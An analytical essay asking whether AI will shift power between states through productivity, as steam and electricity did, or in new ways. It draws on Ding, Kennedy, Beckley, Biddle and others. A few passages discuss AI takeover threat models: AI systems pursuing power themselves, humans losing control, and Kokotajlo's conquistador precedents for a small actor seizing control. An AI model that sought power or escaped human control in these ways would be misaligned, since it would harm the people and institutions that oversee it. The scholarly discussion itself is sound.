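# Is AI a new cause of shifts in military and political power, or one more case of rising productivity?

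## What is the usual pattern, and what would count as a departure from it?

New technology has changed the balance of power between states several times in modern history. Britain industrialised before its rivals and dominated world politics, then lost that position as other countries industrialised. Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will shift power as steam and electricity did, by making economies more productive, or in some way that has no good precedent.

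Power here means the ability of a state or group to get what it wants from others, through force, wealth or control of what they need. Productive efficiency is how much an economy produces from given labour, capital and materials. Economists often write a simple version of this as Y = A × F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and F describes how capital and labour combine. A is total factor productivity, and economists use its growth to measure gains in efficiency. If A rises by a tenth, the same people with the same machines make a tenth more. A machine can raise A, or it can replace labour, so that production needs fewer people. Earlier machines did some of both, but every economy so far has still needed some human labour.

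### The pattern, step by step

In the usual pattern, a new technology raises output, and the states that adopt it well grow faster than the others. Their governments spend part of the added wealth on armed force, and part on loans, trade and alliances that give them influence. Rivals then adopt the technology too, and the lead shrinks. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to other firms, sectors, armed forces and countries. A country needs diffusion through its own economy to gain much from the technology, and later diffusion abroad erodes that gain.

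The inventions that matter most here are general-purpose technologies, which prompt further inventions across most of an economy. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) takes three criteria for them from economic historians. First, the technology must have great potential for continual improvement. Second, it must be pervasive, meaning that many people and industries use it and that they use it for many purposes. Screws are used everywhere, but only for fastening, so they don't qualify. Third, it must have strong complementarities with other technologies, meaning that most of the benefit comes from changes around it. Factory electrification is the standard example. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants to give each machine its own motor, instead of using one engine to turn shafts and belts.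 Aircraft engines improve steadily, but they don't meet the second criterion because they have few kinds of use.

Ding and Dafoe apply the argument to armed forces. Electricity gave navies and armies wireless telegraphy, searchlights, submarine propulsion and electric fire control, and raised the industrial output from which states equip their forces. These changes took many decades and favoured countries whose civilian economies already had the engineers and the electrical industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its output of electricity per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its forces never used electrification as fully as Britain's did. Ding and Dafoe argue explicitly against the idea that laggards always catch up, so the last step of the pattern is less automatic than the short version suggests.

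Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) take much the same view of the history in *AI and International Security*. They write that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often mattered more than particular weapons, and cite the marine chronometer, the telegraph, and the steamships and quinine that extended European military reach. But quinine and the chronometer would not meet Ding and Dafoe's criteria, so the list is better evidence that civilian inventions can shift power than that general-purpose ones do.

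### Two views of AI

People who hold the continuity view expect AI to shift power as earlier technologies did, through productivity, adoption and institutions. They can still expect the shift to be large. Ding and Dafoe think it plausible that AI will be as important as electricity, and they expect its military effects to be broad, delayed and dependent on the industrial base.

People who hold the distinctness view accept that AI will raise productivity. They claim it will also shift power, either through at least one mechanism that earlier technologies lacked or so much faster that the old pattern is no longer a useful guide.

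Much of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Some definitions are weaker. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most tasks that humans perform. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke of AI systems that could together do pretty much all the work people can do, in an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The difference matters because people who do the remaining tasks can still withhold their work, but may have nothing to withhold once AI can do every task.

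### Three senses of "distinct"

Some arguments about whether AI is different remain unresolved because the two sides mean different things by "different." AI could be different in degree, meaning the same process as before but larger or faster. It could be different in mechanism, if it shifted power other than through higher output and wider adoption. Or it could require a different response, so that a policy that made sense for electricity would be wrong for AI.

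AI could differ from earlier technologies in degree and in nothing else. Suppose AI lets the country that adopts it best double its lead in output over its rivals in ten years, where electricity took forty. Factories there still need workers, the army still needs soldiers, and rivals copy the technology and catch up in the following decade. The government would want engineers, infrastructure and firms that adopt new methods quickly, as it would have in 1900, but it would want them sooner.

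Writers disagree about how much the practical sense depends on the other two. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argues that where effort should go depends on what kind of technology people expect AI to be. Someone who expects a single AI system to improve itself rapidly and outstrip everyone should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, and on their safety expertise and culture. If AI is expected to be a general-purpose technology, effort should be spread over a much wider field, because the dangers are what Dafoe calls structural risks. These are harms that are hard to blame on any one person or group, like the suburban sprawl and blitzkrieg warfare that followed the combustion engine.

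### Five tests

The continuity and distinctness views lead to different expectations on at least five points, and evidence can bear on each of them.

*Pace* is whether relative positions between states shift in years rather than decades. Pruet and colleagues describe a hypothetical departure in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years later, navies would have a century's worth of advances, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. These submarines carry American nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. But the example concerns research, which is only part of the delay. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told the same group that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it.

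*Durability* is whether leads widen instead of eroding. Segal suggests in *The AI Balance of Power* that countries such as India and Japan may never catch up with the United States and China if building the best models keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, capital and compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems), and if those models can speed up AI development. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a more exotic route in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim the unowned resources of the solar system, gain perhaps a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth, and outgrow everyone else without fighting. That scenario is remote, but it shows how a temporary lead could last if the leader uses it to gain something that rivals cannot later copy.

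*Conversion* is the question of whether AI gives a state military power out of proportion to its economic output. In the usual pattern, a state with an economy a fifth larger than its rival's can afford roughly a fifth more military power, depending on how much it chooses to spend and how well it spends it. It would be a departure if a state with a modest economic lead could disable its rival's nuclear forces or overwhelm its rival's army with little loss.

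*Dependence on people* is about whether production and coercion stop needing workers and soldiers. In the formula, this means whether L falls towards zero in the military as well as in production. Garfinkel pointed out to Lempel and colleagues that once machines can do nearly everything, most people have little economic value to offer, which could harm their political representation as well as their incomes. No earlier general-purpose technology came close to ending this dependence. Steam and electricity changed which workers an economy needed, but rulers still needed workers.

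*Agency* is whether the technology itself can hold and use power. An electric generator has no aims, so every shift of power that followed from electricity was between people. AI systems that pursue goals over long periods could in principle compete for power themselves. This is separate from the influence of the companies that build them. Segal may well be right to treat the leading AI laboratories as geopolitical actors in their own right, but a company is a group of people, and the East India Company held territory and commanded an army long before computers existed.

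A "yes" to any of the five questions supports the distinctness view only if the answer for earlier technologies was "no". Pace is slightly different from the other four, because the continuity view can accommodate a modest speed-up as a difference of degree. The old pattern would stop being useful only if the speed-up were very large.

### Who holds what

Dafoe sorts opinion into three perspectives. The mainstream one treats AI as a general-purpose technology. He places it closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts, and it fits the continuity view best. The superintelligence perspective, which he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, centres on AI vastly more capable than humans. He puts an "ecology" perspective between these two, with the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler, in which many AI systems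 together come to exceed human abilities and no single one takes over. Amadori and colleagues sort opinion by expected outcome instead. Proponents of what they call the dominance doctrine think the first state or company to build superintelligent AI will gain overwhelming power over all others, which amounts to a "yes" on durability and conversion. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. Those who hold the extinction doctrine agree about the speed and scale but expect humans to lose control of the AI, which amounts to a "yes" on agency. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many or most human tasks but leaves existing economic and geopolitical arrangements recognisable.

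Many people fit none of these views neatly. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge between doctrines, and Dafoe regards his perspectives as compatible, since superintelligence, if it came, would emerge into a world that ordinary AI had already reshaped. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped run the research group Epoch AI, is also hard to place. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he objected to the phrase "intelligence explosion", the usual name for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He compared it to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Someone who accepts that comparison can still expect a transformation as large as industrialisation, with cleverer machines as only one part of it.

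### Can anyone influence the outcome?

The choice between the two views also affects how much the people now building and governing AI can hope to change. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to turn out well for people living today. Although industrialisation was about as important as events get, it is still unclear what this man should have done. Garfinkel says he lacked leverage, which importance alone does not provide. Leverage requires an outcome that could go either way and then last, with good or bad effects that someone could have foreseen.

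In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel moved the date to 1750 and considered how a far-sighted person might have tried to help whichever country would make the best leader, spread the new methods faster, or speed up growth in general. He doubted that any of this would have done much. England did become extremely dominant, but its position had faded considerably within two hundred years, and the institutions of the time may have largely determined what happened, whatever one person or even a large organisation did.

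The argument is aimed at people who care about outcomes centuries away, and it is much weaker for anyone else. An Indian weaver or a Chinese official in 1840 had good reason to care who had industrialised first, and a government planning for 2040 has good reason to care who leads in AI. But Garfinkel's example does undermine the claim that whoever leads in AI will permanently determine the outcome.

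The usual reply is that some early decisions last, an effect known as lock-in. Garfinkel's examples were the American constitution, whose separation of powers still operates after more than two centuries, and the international order that came out of the Second World War, but he was not much persuaded. Ancient Egypt was a dominant power for thousands of years but has left little mark on how the world now runs, and apart from the major religions he found few choices that had lasted so long. Predicting which choices will prove good is harder still. He allowed that AI might differ, because if people eventually step back from running the economy and government and put their values and institutions into software, those could prove far more stable than anything written on paper. He was much less sure how much this bears on decisions made today.

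MacAskill builds on that exception in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and predictably change how good that future is. He argues that past turmoil is weak evidence that turmoil will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, cannot fix their successors' values, and have no institution that reliably carries out their wishes afterwards. AGI could remove those limits. A dominant power could train an AGI with the goal of enforcing a constitution, give it authority over the military and police machines, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. Whether the United States or China became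 the dominant power could then matter for a very long time, even if the form of government changed a good deal.

A commenter on MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, objected that those who lock themselves in will lose to those who can still change. MacAskill can answer this only where competition has stopped, either because one power dominates or because defence has become so strong that outsiders cannot interfere. He also assumes that AGI is at least reasonably likely to arrive within current lifetimes and set off explosive technological progress, though he is not confident that AGI-enforced institutions or a global concentration of power will come about. The reply to Garfinkel therefore depends heavily on the distinctness view, and most of all on durability. If leads in AI erode as Britain's did, a state that gives its AI systems a constitution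 to enforce in 2035 will face capable rivals by 2060, and the objection from 1750 will apply to AI almost unchanged.

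## How have gains in productivity shifted power between states?

The continuity view draws on older theories about why great powers rise and decline. The historian Paul Kennedy gave the best-known version in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). The political scientists A. F. K. Organski (1958) and Robert Gilpin (1981) had made related arguments before him. All three start from the fact that economies grow at different rates, but they disagree about what happens next.

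Kennedy's book traces how growth has usually affected states' relative military power over five centuries, and attributes faster growth to better ways of organising work as well as to new technology. In the New Statesman (2023), Kennedy repeated the book's conclusion that no nation can expect to stay first for ever. He also thought that leading powers hasten their own decline through what he called imperial overstretch. A dominant state acquires territory and allies to defend, and if it spends too much of its income on defending them, it has less to invest, which slows its growth further. The Los Angeles Times review (1988) pointed out that Kennedy himself considered the basic claim, that growth affects relative military power, unsurprising.

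Gilpin put more weight on rules. A dominant state arranges borders, trade and prestige to suit itself, then has to pay for garrisons and subsidies to preserve those arrangements, and these costs tend to rise. Meanwhile, its techniques spread to other countries, which grow faster and don't have the same expenses. Eventually a rising state has much more power than the existing arrangements reflect, and it tries to change them once it expects to gain more than it would lose by trying.

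Organski's power transition theory is mostly about what happens inside countries. A state's power depends on how many people can work and fight, how productive they are, and how well the government can draw on what they produce. Power grows quickly while a country industrialises and slowly afterwards. A populous country that industrialises late should therefore overtake a smaller one that industrialised early, and Organski expected China to do so eventually. *Great Power Competition between China and the United States* (Udosen, Etukudo and Umo-udo, 2026) uses the theory for its other purpose, explaining when conflict between large states is most dangerous.

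None of this shows which country will grow fastest. Kennedy expected Japan and China to rise, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Europe to decline. Nau objects that only the Soviet forecast proved correct. He argues that the others failed because Kennedy ignored national identities and the domestic institutions that motivate people to create wealth. Reforms revived the American and European economies, while delays in reform slowed Asia's. China's growth since then makes Nau's verdict look too harsh, but he is right about Japan, and right that the theory needs to explain why some countries grow faster than others.

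### Britain, then the United States

The standard figures for the nineteenth century are estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which Kennedy used. The table takes shares of world manufacturing from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* and manufacturing per head from Macmillan's textbook *A History of Western Society*, which describes the data as far from perfect.

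| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, share of world output (%) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States, share (%) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany, share (%) | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China, share (%) | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| Britain, per head (Britain in 1900 = 100) | 10 | 16 | 64 | 87 | 100 |
| United States, per head | 4 | 9 | 21 | 38 | 69 |
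| Germany, per head | 8 | 8 | 15 | 25 | 52 |
| China, per head | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Britain took 110 years to rise from under 2% of world manufacturing to level with China, with most of the rise between 1800 and 1860. The United States rose faster, manufacturing about a third as much as Britain in 1860 and overtaking it at some point between 1880 and 1900. Its manufacturing output per head was still behind Britain's in 1900, by 69 to 100, but was ahead by 126 to 115 in 1913. By then the United States also had about twice as many people, so its total manufacturing output must have been well over twice Britain's.

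British manufacturing per head grew from 87 in 1880 to 115 in 1913, but Britain's share fell because American and German industry grew faster. This is what Kennedy, Gilpin and Organski mean by uneven growth, and it explains how a country can lose rank without making an obvious mistake. Even the quicker of these two changes took decades, which is the baseline for the test of pace. Military strength took longer still to shift, since the United States kept a small army until 1917.

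### New industries or wide adoption?

Researchers who agree that productivity matters disagree about how a country gets ahead in it. The usual answer is leading-sector theory. In a book review, the IMF (2024) calls the theory widely accepted and credits Kennedy and other historians with popularising it. According to this theory, a breakthrough creates a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or chemicals in the 1870s. The country whose firms dominate the industry earns monopoly profits from the rest of the world, and its economy pulls ahead until others learn to compete. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers have historically become hegemons "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors."

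Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote *Engines of Power*, disagrees. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, Ding (2021), which he developed into a book, he argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whoever invented it. As with the electrified factories, the gains come only after engineers have adapted the technology to each industry, so they depend on how many competent engineers a country has. Ding calls the schools, universities and technical associations that train them "skill infrastructure". In his theory, a country with enough of it sustains higher productivity growth than its rivals for decades and becomes the leading economy.

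Leading-sector theory predicts that the winner will be the country with the best inventors and the largest exports in the newest industries, and that it will pull ahead early. Under Ding's theory, the winner may be mediocre at invention, and its gains should appear across many industries and take a generation or more.

### Three industrial revolutions

In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding told Jordan Schneider that Britain rose in the first industrial revolution because iron machinery and mechanisation slowly spread through its economy, a process Britain handled better than France and the Netherlands. People tend to credit cotton instead. James Watt mattered less than the many ordinary mechanics and machinists who could install and repair machines. Britain trained many of them informally, through night lectures at mechanics' institutes.

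Germany is the harder case for leading-sector theory. Between 1870 and 1914 it had the most advanced chemical industry and many of the best scientists, yet the United States became the leading economy. According to a *New Yorker* article by Chang Che, Ding found in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the key innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles. Ding attributes the American lead to interchangeable manufacture, the use of machine tools to make parts so uniform that any one fits any machine of the same kind. The method spread across industries, including sewing machines and bicycles. Land-grant universities, which the federal government had endowed with land, trained practical mechanical engineers all over the country.

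That is strong evidence against the idea that the country that invents a technology gains the most power from it. It is weaker evidence for Ding's own mechanism, because a large internal market and plentiful coal and land would also help explain American growth. His choice of technology is also debatable. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology from the period, but manufacturers were still rebuilding their factories around it after the United States had overtaken Britain, so Ding needed an earlier technology.

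Japan never overtook the United States, though many Americans in the 1980s expected it to. By then Japanese firms had taken large parts of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components. Henry Kissinger warned in the *Washington Post* that Japan's economic strength would turn into military power, and in one poll from the late 1980s more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Japan's total factor productivity reached about 90% of the American level, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding attributes this to Japanese firms falling behind in using computers. Japan had a few excellent university departments but trained too few software engineers, while the more decentralised American universities quickly built up computer science and drew students from abroad.

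Japan led in the right industries but did not become the leading economy, so leading-sector theory clearly fails here. But Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to Japan's stagnation, and it is impossible to tell from a single country how much of the shortfall came from each cause. The Soviet Union, his further example, trained huge numbers of scientists and launched Sputnik, but the CIA judged in a 1969 report that it lacked the means to spread new methods through its economy. This case has the same problem, because central planning held back much else besides computers.

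Because there have been so few industrial revolutions to study, Ding also ran a statistical test. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on his book in the journal *Asia Policy*, describes the test as covering a broader sample of countries than the great powers. It relates the strength of a country's training in software engineering to how widely the country uses computers. Drezner counts the book's quantitative evidence, along with its case studies, as support for the thesis. However, the test covers only the link from skills to adoption. The evidence on whether wider adoption then makes a country powerful still comes from the historical cases, and most of the countries in a broad sample were never candidates for great-power status.

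### What Ding expects of AI

Ding's theory makes him more optimistic about the United States than most people who judge countries by their patents. China does well on research spending, scientific publications and patents, but these mostly measure invention. It lags in software training, in ordinary firms' use of digital technology, and in how well its economy absorbs that technology. In his 2024 book, Ding judged the United States better placed to develop the skills that AI requires. An earlier article, which Ding summarises in *Research*, concluded that China was far from a science and technology superpower.

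He told Schneider that revolutionary technologies have often needed four or five decades to spread through society. If that holds for AI, neither country will see most of the benefit for a long time, and a policy that only protects this year's best model neglects the more important task of spreading its use. He would train many more people to adapt existing models to particular businesses, partly through community colleges, and would give small firms and ordinary universities better access to compute. He also mentions vouchers to help small companies learn from leading ones. In the roundtable he criticises American officials for concentrating on keeping new techniques from China, and calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) lists Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi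 Sunak among those who have noticed the book.

Schneider suggested that the long delay might not recur with AI, because earlier technologies had to wait for national markets and ways of financing new firms to develop, and these now exist. He also thought that rapid change might provoke legislation that slows adoption. The historical lag is therefore probably a poor guide to the exact timing, even if the order of events is the same as before.

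### What the critics say

Drezner accepts that earlier scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors, but one of his several objections is that Ding can identify general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. If green technology spreads more widely than AI, a government that trained AI engineers will have prepared for the wrong revolution. Ding replies that researchers can make a reasonable guess in advance. One method is to find the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and count how many different technological classes they fall into. This would distinguish electricity from a new kind of dye. But Ding's own history requires picking interchangeable manufacture over chemicals in 1870, and the method probably would not have done that.

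Drezner's larger objection is that the theory leaves out politics. In it, countries that spread the technology win and the others lose, with no choices or trade-offs. But adoption always harms someone, and the people harmed may be able to block it. A change in countries' rank may also begin decades before it becomes visible, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Drezner writes that if Ding is right, even the best strategy for staying ahead fails when another country adopts the technology faster.

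Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a similar point about what they call political firewalls, citing efforts by the Trump administration and Congress to block renewable energy. They also want the institutions that spread technology well to be identified in advance, so that the theory can't be made to fit whatever institutions the winner had. The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful adoption, since technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy in use.

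Ding concedes some of this. He suggests that training and adoption policies attract weak support because their benefits are spread over many people, whereas a subsidy for one industry has a few beneficiaries who will lobby for it. Decentralised systems may cope better because local universities can respond to demand without waiting for a national plan. He does not specify which institutions work best, since they have ranged from night lectures to computer science degrees. He says his job was to find the answer, and that politicians are responsible for acting on it even if they find the advice hard to follow.

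That is a fair reply to a complaint about usefulness, but Drezner's objection also applies to the explanation. If political struggles decide which countries train engineers and let old industries shrink, then diffusion is only an intermediate step, and a forecast about AI has to begin with those struggles. Diffusion could still be important, and the leading-sector account has the same gap.

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and so might drive its own diffusion. This question could matter more than anything else in the roundtable. In Ding's theory, the supply of skilled engineers limits how fast a technology spreads, and an AI system that could adapt itself to a factory or a tax office would reduce the need for them. A country with few engineers but access to such systems could then catch up quickly, and the long American investment in training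 people would be worth less.

### Measuring power

The remaining dispute in the roundtable is about how to weigh a country's size against its output per head. The political scientist David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. China has four times the American population, so by his reckoning it can match total American output with a quarter of the output per head. Ding answers that great powers need economies that are both large and efficient. He measures power with an index by the political scientist Michael Beckley, which multiplies GDP (the total value of what a country produces in a year) by GDP per head.

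The reason for multiplying is that a large population uses up much of what it produces. If two countries have the same GDP but one has ten times as many people, its government must leave far more of that output for food, welfare and internal order before it can spend anything on influence abroad. GDP alone ignores these costs. GDP per head alone would make Switzerland a great power. With Y for GDP and N for population, the index is

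Y × (Y / N) = Y² / N

Nineteenth-century Britain and China show the difference this makes, though Bairoch's figures cover only manufacturing. In 1860 the two countries had almost identical shares of world manufacturing, at 19.9% and 19.7%. Multiplying each share by output per head gives Britain a score of 19.9 × 64, or about 1,270, and China a score of 19.7 × 4, or about 80, so Britain's score is about sixteen times China's. In 1800 China still led on both measures, by nearly eight to one in total output but only about three to one on the index.

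The index is much closer to what happened. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, when China still made more in total. Manufacturing figures exaggerate Britain's lead on the index because they leave out farming, which produced most of China's output and counts towards GDP. But the index favours Britain even when calculated with GDP. It squares GDP and divides by population, and China had roughly fifteen times as many people in the middle of the century, so Britain needed only about a quarter of China's GDP (1 divided by the square root of 15) to match China's score.

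The United States overtook Britain a little later on the same index than it did in total output. In 1900 it produced more than Britain, but Britain's higher output per head kept it ahead on the index, by about 1,850 to 1,630. By 1913 the United States led in both total output and output per head. This fits Ding's account, in which the United States became the leading power shortly before the First World War by combining size with efficiency.

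The index doubles Kang's threshold for present-day China. A country with four times the American population needs twice the American GDP to match the American score, which means half the American output per head instead of a quarter. Ding puts Chinese GDP at around 65% of American GDP, which gives China about a tenth of the American score.

However, Beckley's index squares GDP, so it also squares any error in GDP. Ding says that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71% of the American figure and its GDP per head 85%. Japan had about half the American population, so both figures cannot be right on the same set of prices. The 71% would imply that the average Japanese produced far more than the average American, and would make Japan about as powerful as the United States, which hardly anyone believes. The likely cause is the strong yen, which raised the dollar value of Japanese output. For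 China, exchange rates have the opposite effect. At domestic prices, which allow for cheaper goods and labour, China's economy is already larger than America's, and its score would be several times higher than at market exchange rates. The index corrects the worst mistake of measuring power by total output, but it cannot settle how close China is to the United States.

Beckley told Tufts Now (2026) that rapid industrial growth let Britain overtake China, and let Germany and Russia return as military powers after the First World War. He doubts that productivity will produce many new great powers soon. He thinks their emergence has now stalled, and that Russia and China both face economic and demographic obstacles.

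### AI as a change in the ordinary inputs

AI could alter that forecast if it raised output or made up for a shrinking workforce. *The Global Transition* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) models both effects to 2100. It represents faster AI as faster growth in capital's share, the part of national income that goes to owners of machines, software and other assets rather than to workers. In its "transformative" case, this share grows ten times faster than it has recently. With 2024 demographics, the United States then produces 25.3% of world GDP in 2100 and China 16.9%. In the model, AI reinforces the effect of demographics in favour of the United States. But the model is also calibrated to give the United States a technological edge over China throughout the century, so its results don't cover a future in which China leads in AI.

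In a report on AGI and competition between the United States and China, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, lists growth as one of five ways AI might change the balance of power. The other four are influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. CNAS also warns that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth and influence.

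*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that scholars tend to treat AI as a separate capability or as a matter for one sector, when it could change the sources of power themselves. Organski's power transition theory can already account for such a technology, because it derives power from demographic, economic and political capacity. AI could do work for which an ageing country lacks people, make the remaining workers more productive, and help a government collect taxes and run its services.

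The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of the size of these effects. On this account, AI looks like a powerful addition to a familiar process, which is the most adaptable version of the continuity view. The demographic part is the least certain to apply to AI. Organski expected populous countries to overtake smaller ones because industrial methods spread while populations stay unequal. If a state can add workers by building data centres, its population no longer limits its output in the same way, and China's four-to-one advantage in population matters much less.

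## Has military power ever shifted without a matching shift in production?

Kennedy's history begins around 1500, but the production figures that best support it begin in 1750. Before then, poor peoples often conquered rich ones, so productivity has not always decided which states were powerful. Those conquests are precedents for one way AI might break the usual pattern, by giving someone military power without first making their economy more productive.

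### Conquest before industry

In the thirteenth century the Mongols, who probably numbered about a million, conquered northern China, Central Asia, Persia and much of Russia. By 1279 they had also taken southern China, which may have had the most productive economy in the world. The Mongol economy produced little except animals. But life on the steppe taught nearly every man to ride and shoot, so the Mongols could raise a huge cavalry with little extra training. Good cavalry could defeat almost any army of the period. According to the Dupuy Institute, the military analyst Trevor Dupuy counted Genghis Khan's army among only six in history whose weapons and tactics fitted together well enough to win decisively with few losses.

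This exception lasted for centuries, until better firearms and supply systems gave settled states the advantage. The Qing dynasty destroyed the last great steppe power, the Dzungars, in the 1750s. Even the Mongols had needed Chinese and Muslim engineers to capture walled cities.

Small Spanish and Portuguese forces are a stranger case. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, uses three of them in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that someone could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. Francisco Pizarro brought down the Inca empire in much the same way. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo says Afonso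 had completed this plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515.

Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of these conquests. If Cortés had given his steel, horses and guns to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the other part was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders and misjudged what they would do.

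Commenters objected that smallpox was the main reason the invaders won. It killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war, and it killed perhaps 60% to 90% of the population within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that even after a 90% loss, the invaders would still have been outnumbered hundreds to one, and that disease did not help Afonso at all. The two sides disagree about whether a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps a tenth of its strength. The critics are probably right that it keeps much less, because the dead include the people who give orders and the people who know how to carry them out.

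Local allies weaken the precedent more. Kokotajlo himself estimates that about 98% of Cortés's army was native, so the war was between two large Mexican coalitions, one led by Spaniards. He accepts this and suggests that an AI takeover might likewise look like a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The precedent is still useful in that form, but it depends on the victims being divided and inexperienced. In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers with far better weapons, but it knew what had happened to China, had time to copy Western methods, and kept its independence.

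### What wins battles

Since industrialisation, the usual explanation for a poor army beating a rich one has been that the poor army fought more skilfully or cared more about the outcome. Political scientists disagree about how much of that skill comes from wealth.

Biddle (2006) argues in *Military Power* that how armies use their forces matters more than how much equipment they have. By 1914, firepower was so deadly that soldiers could no longer cross open ground in large groups and survive. By 1918, armies had worked out a solution, which Biddle calls the modern system. Troops use cover, spread out, and advance in small units while other units fire to keep the enemy down. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together, and commanders defend in depth and hold back reserves. An army that does all this is much less vulnerable to enemy weapons, even very advanced ones. Many armies can't do it,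 because it is complicated and has political drawbacks. Iraq used modern equipment badly in 1991, while North Vietnam fought well from 1965 to 1972 despite being poorly equipped.

Biddle tested the theory on three campaigns: Germany's Operation Michael in 1918, Britain's failed Operation Goodwood breakout in Normandy in 1944, and the Gulf War of 1991. According to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, his theory explained these campaigns better than theories based on numbers or technology, even though the campaigns seemed likely to favour those theories. He got the same result using statistics and computer simulations. He also claims that the standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting outcomes.

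*Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley 2010) argues that those tests were unfair. Biddle compared total resources with casualty ratios, but a casualty ratio measures how well each soldier fights, and there is little reason to expect a bigger army to have better soldiers. Russia sent men into battle without rifles in both world wars because it had plenty of men and little capital. A fair test would use output per head. Beckley expects richer countries to fight better because they can build and maintain complex equipment and have more people with the skills to train and run an army. Fascist Italy spent more on defence in the mid-1930s than Britain, France or the United States, yet entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft.

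Beckley reused data from Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004). They had corrected a US Army database of 381 battles since 1900, and concluded that education, good relations between soldiers and politicians, and Western culture explained why democracies seemed to fight well. Beckley repeated their main analysis on the 223 battles with enough information, then added income. His result, leaving out the other variables, was

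log(attacker's casualties / defender's casualties) = −1.89 × (attacker's share of the two sides' combined GDP per head) + …

The attacker's share is one half if the two sides are equally rich, and two thirds if the attacker is twice as rich. If Beckley used natural logarithms, that increase reduces the attacker's casualties per enemy casualty by a little over a quarter. Education and Western culture stopped being significant once he included income. In a separate test, military spending per soldier remained significant when he included income, but not when he added the other variables. He also found that democracy made armies fight worse.

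This is good evidence that armies from richer countries tend to fight better, but it leaves much room for exceptions. Adding income raised the share of variation the model explained from 42% to only 46%. Beckley also notes in a footnote that when he measured development by steel production or energy use, its effect was no longer significant once he included culture. Most importantly, as Biddle and Long point out, the data don't include tactics, so Beckley could not test Biddle's main claim directly. Beckley and Biddle could both be right if wealth helps an army learn the modern system but doesn't guarantee that it will.

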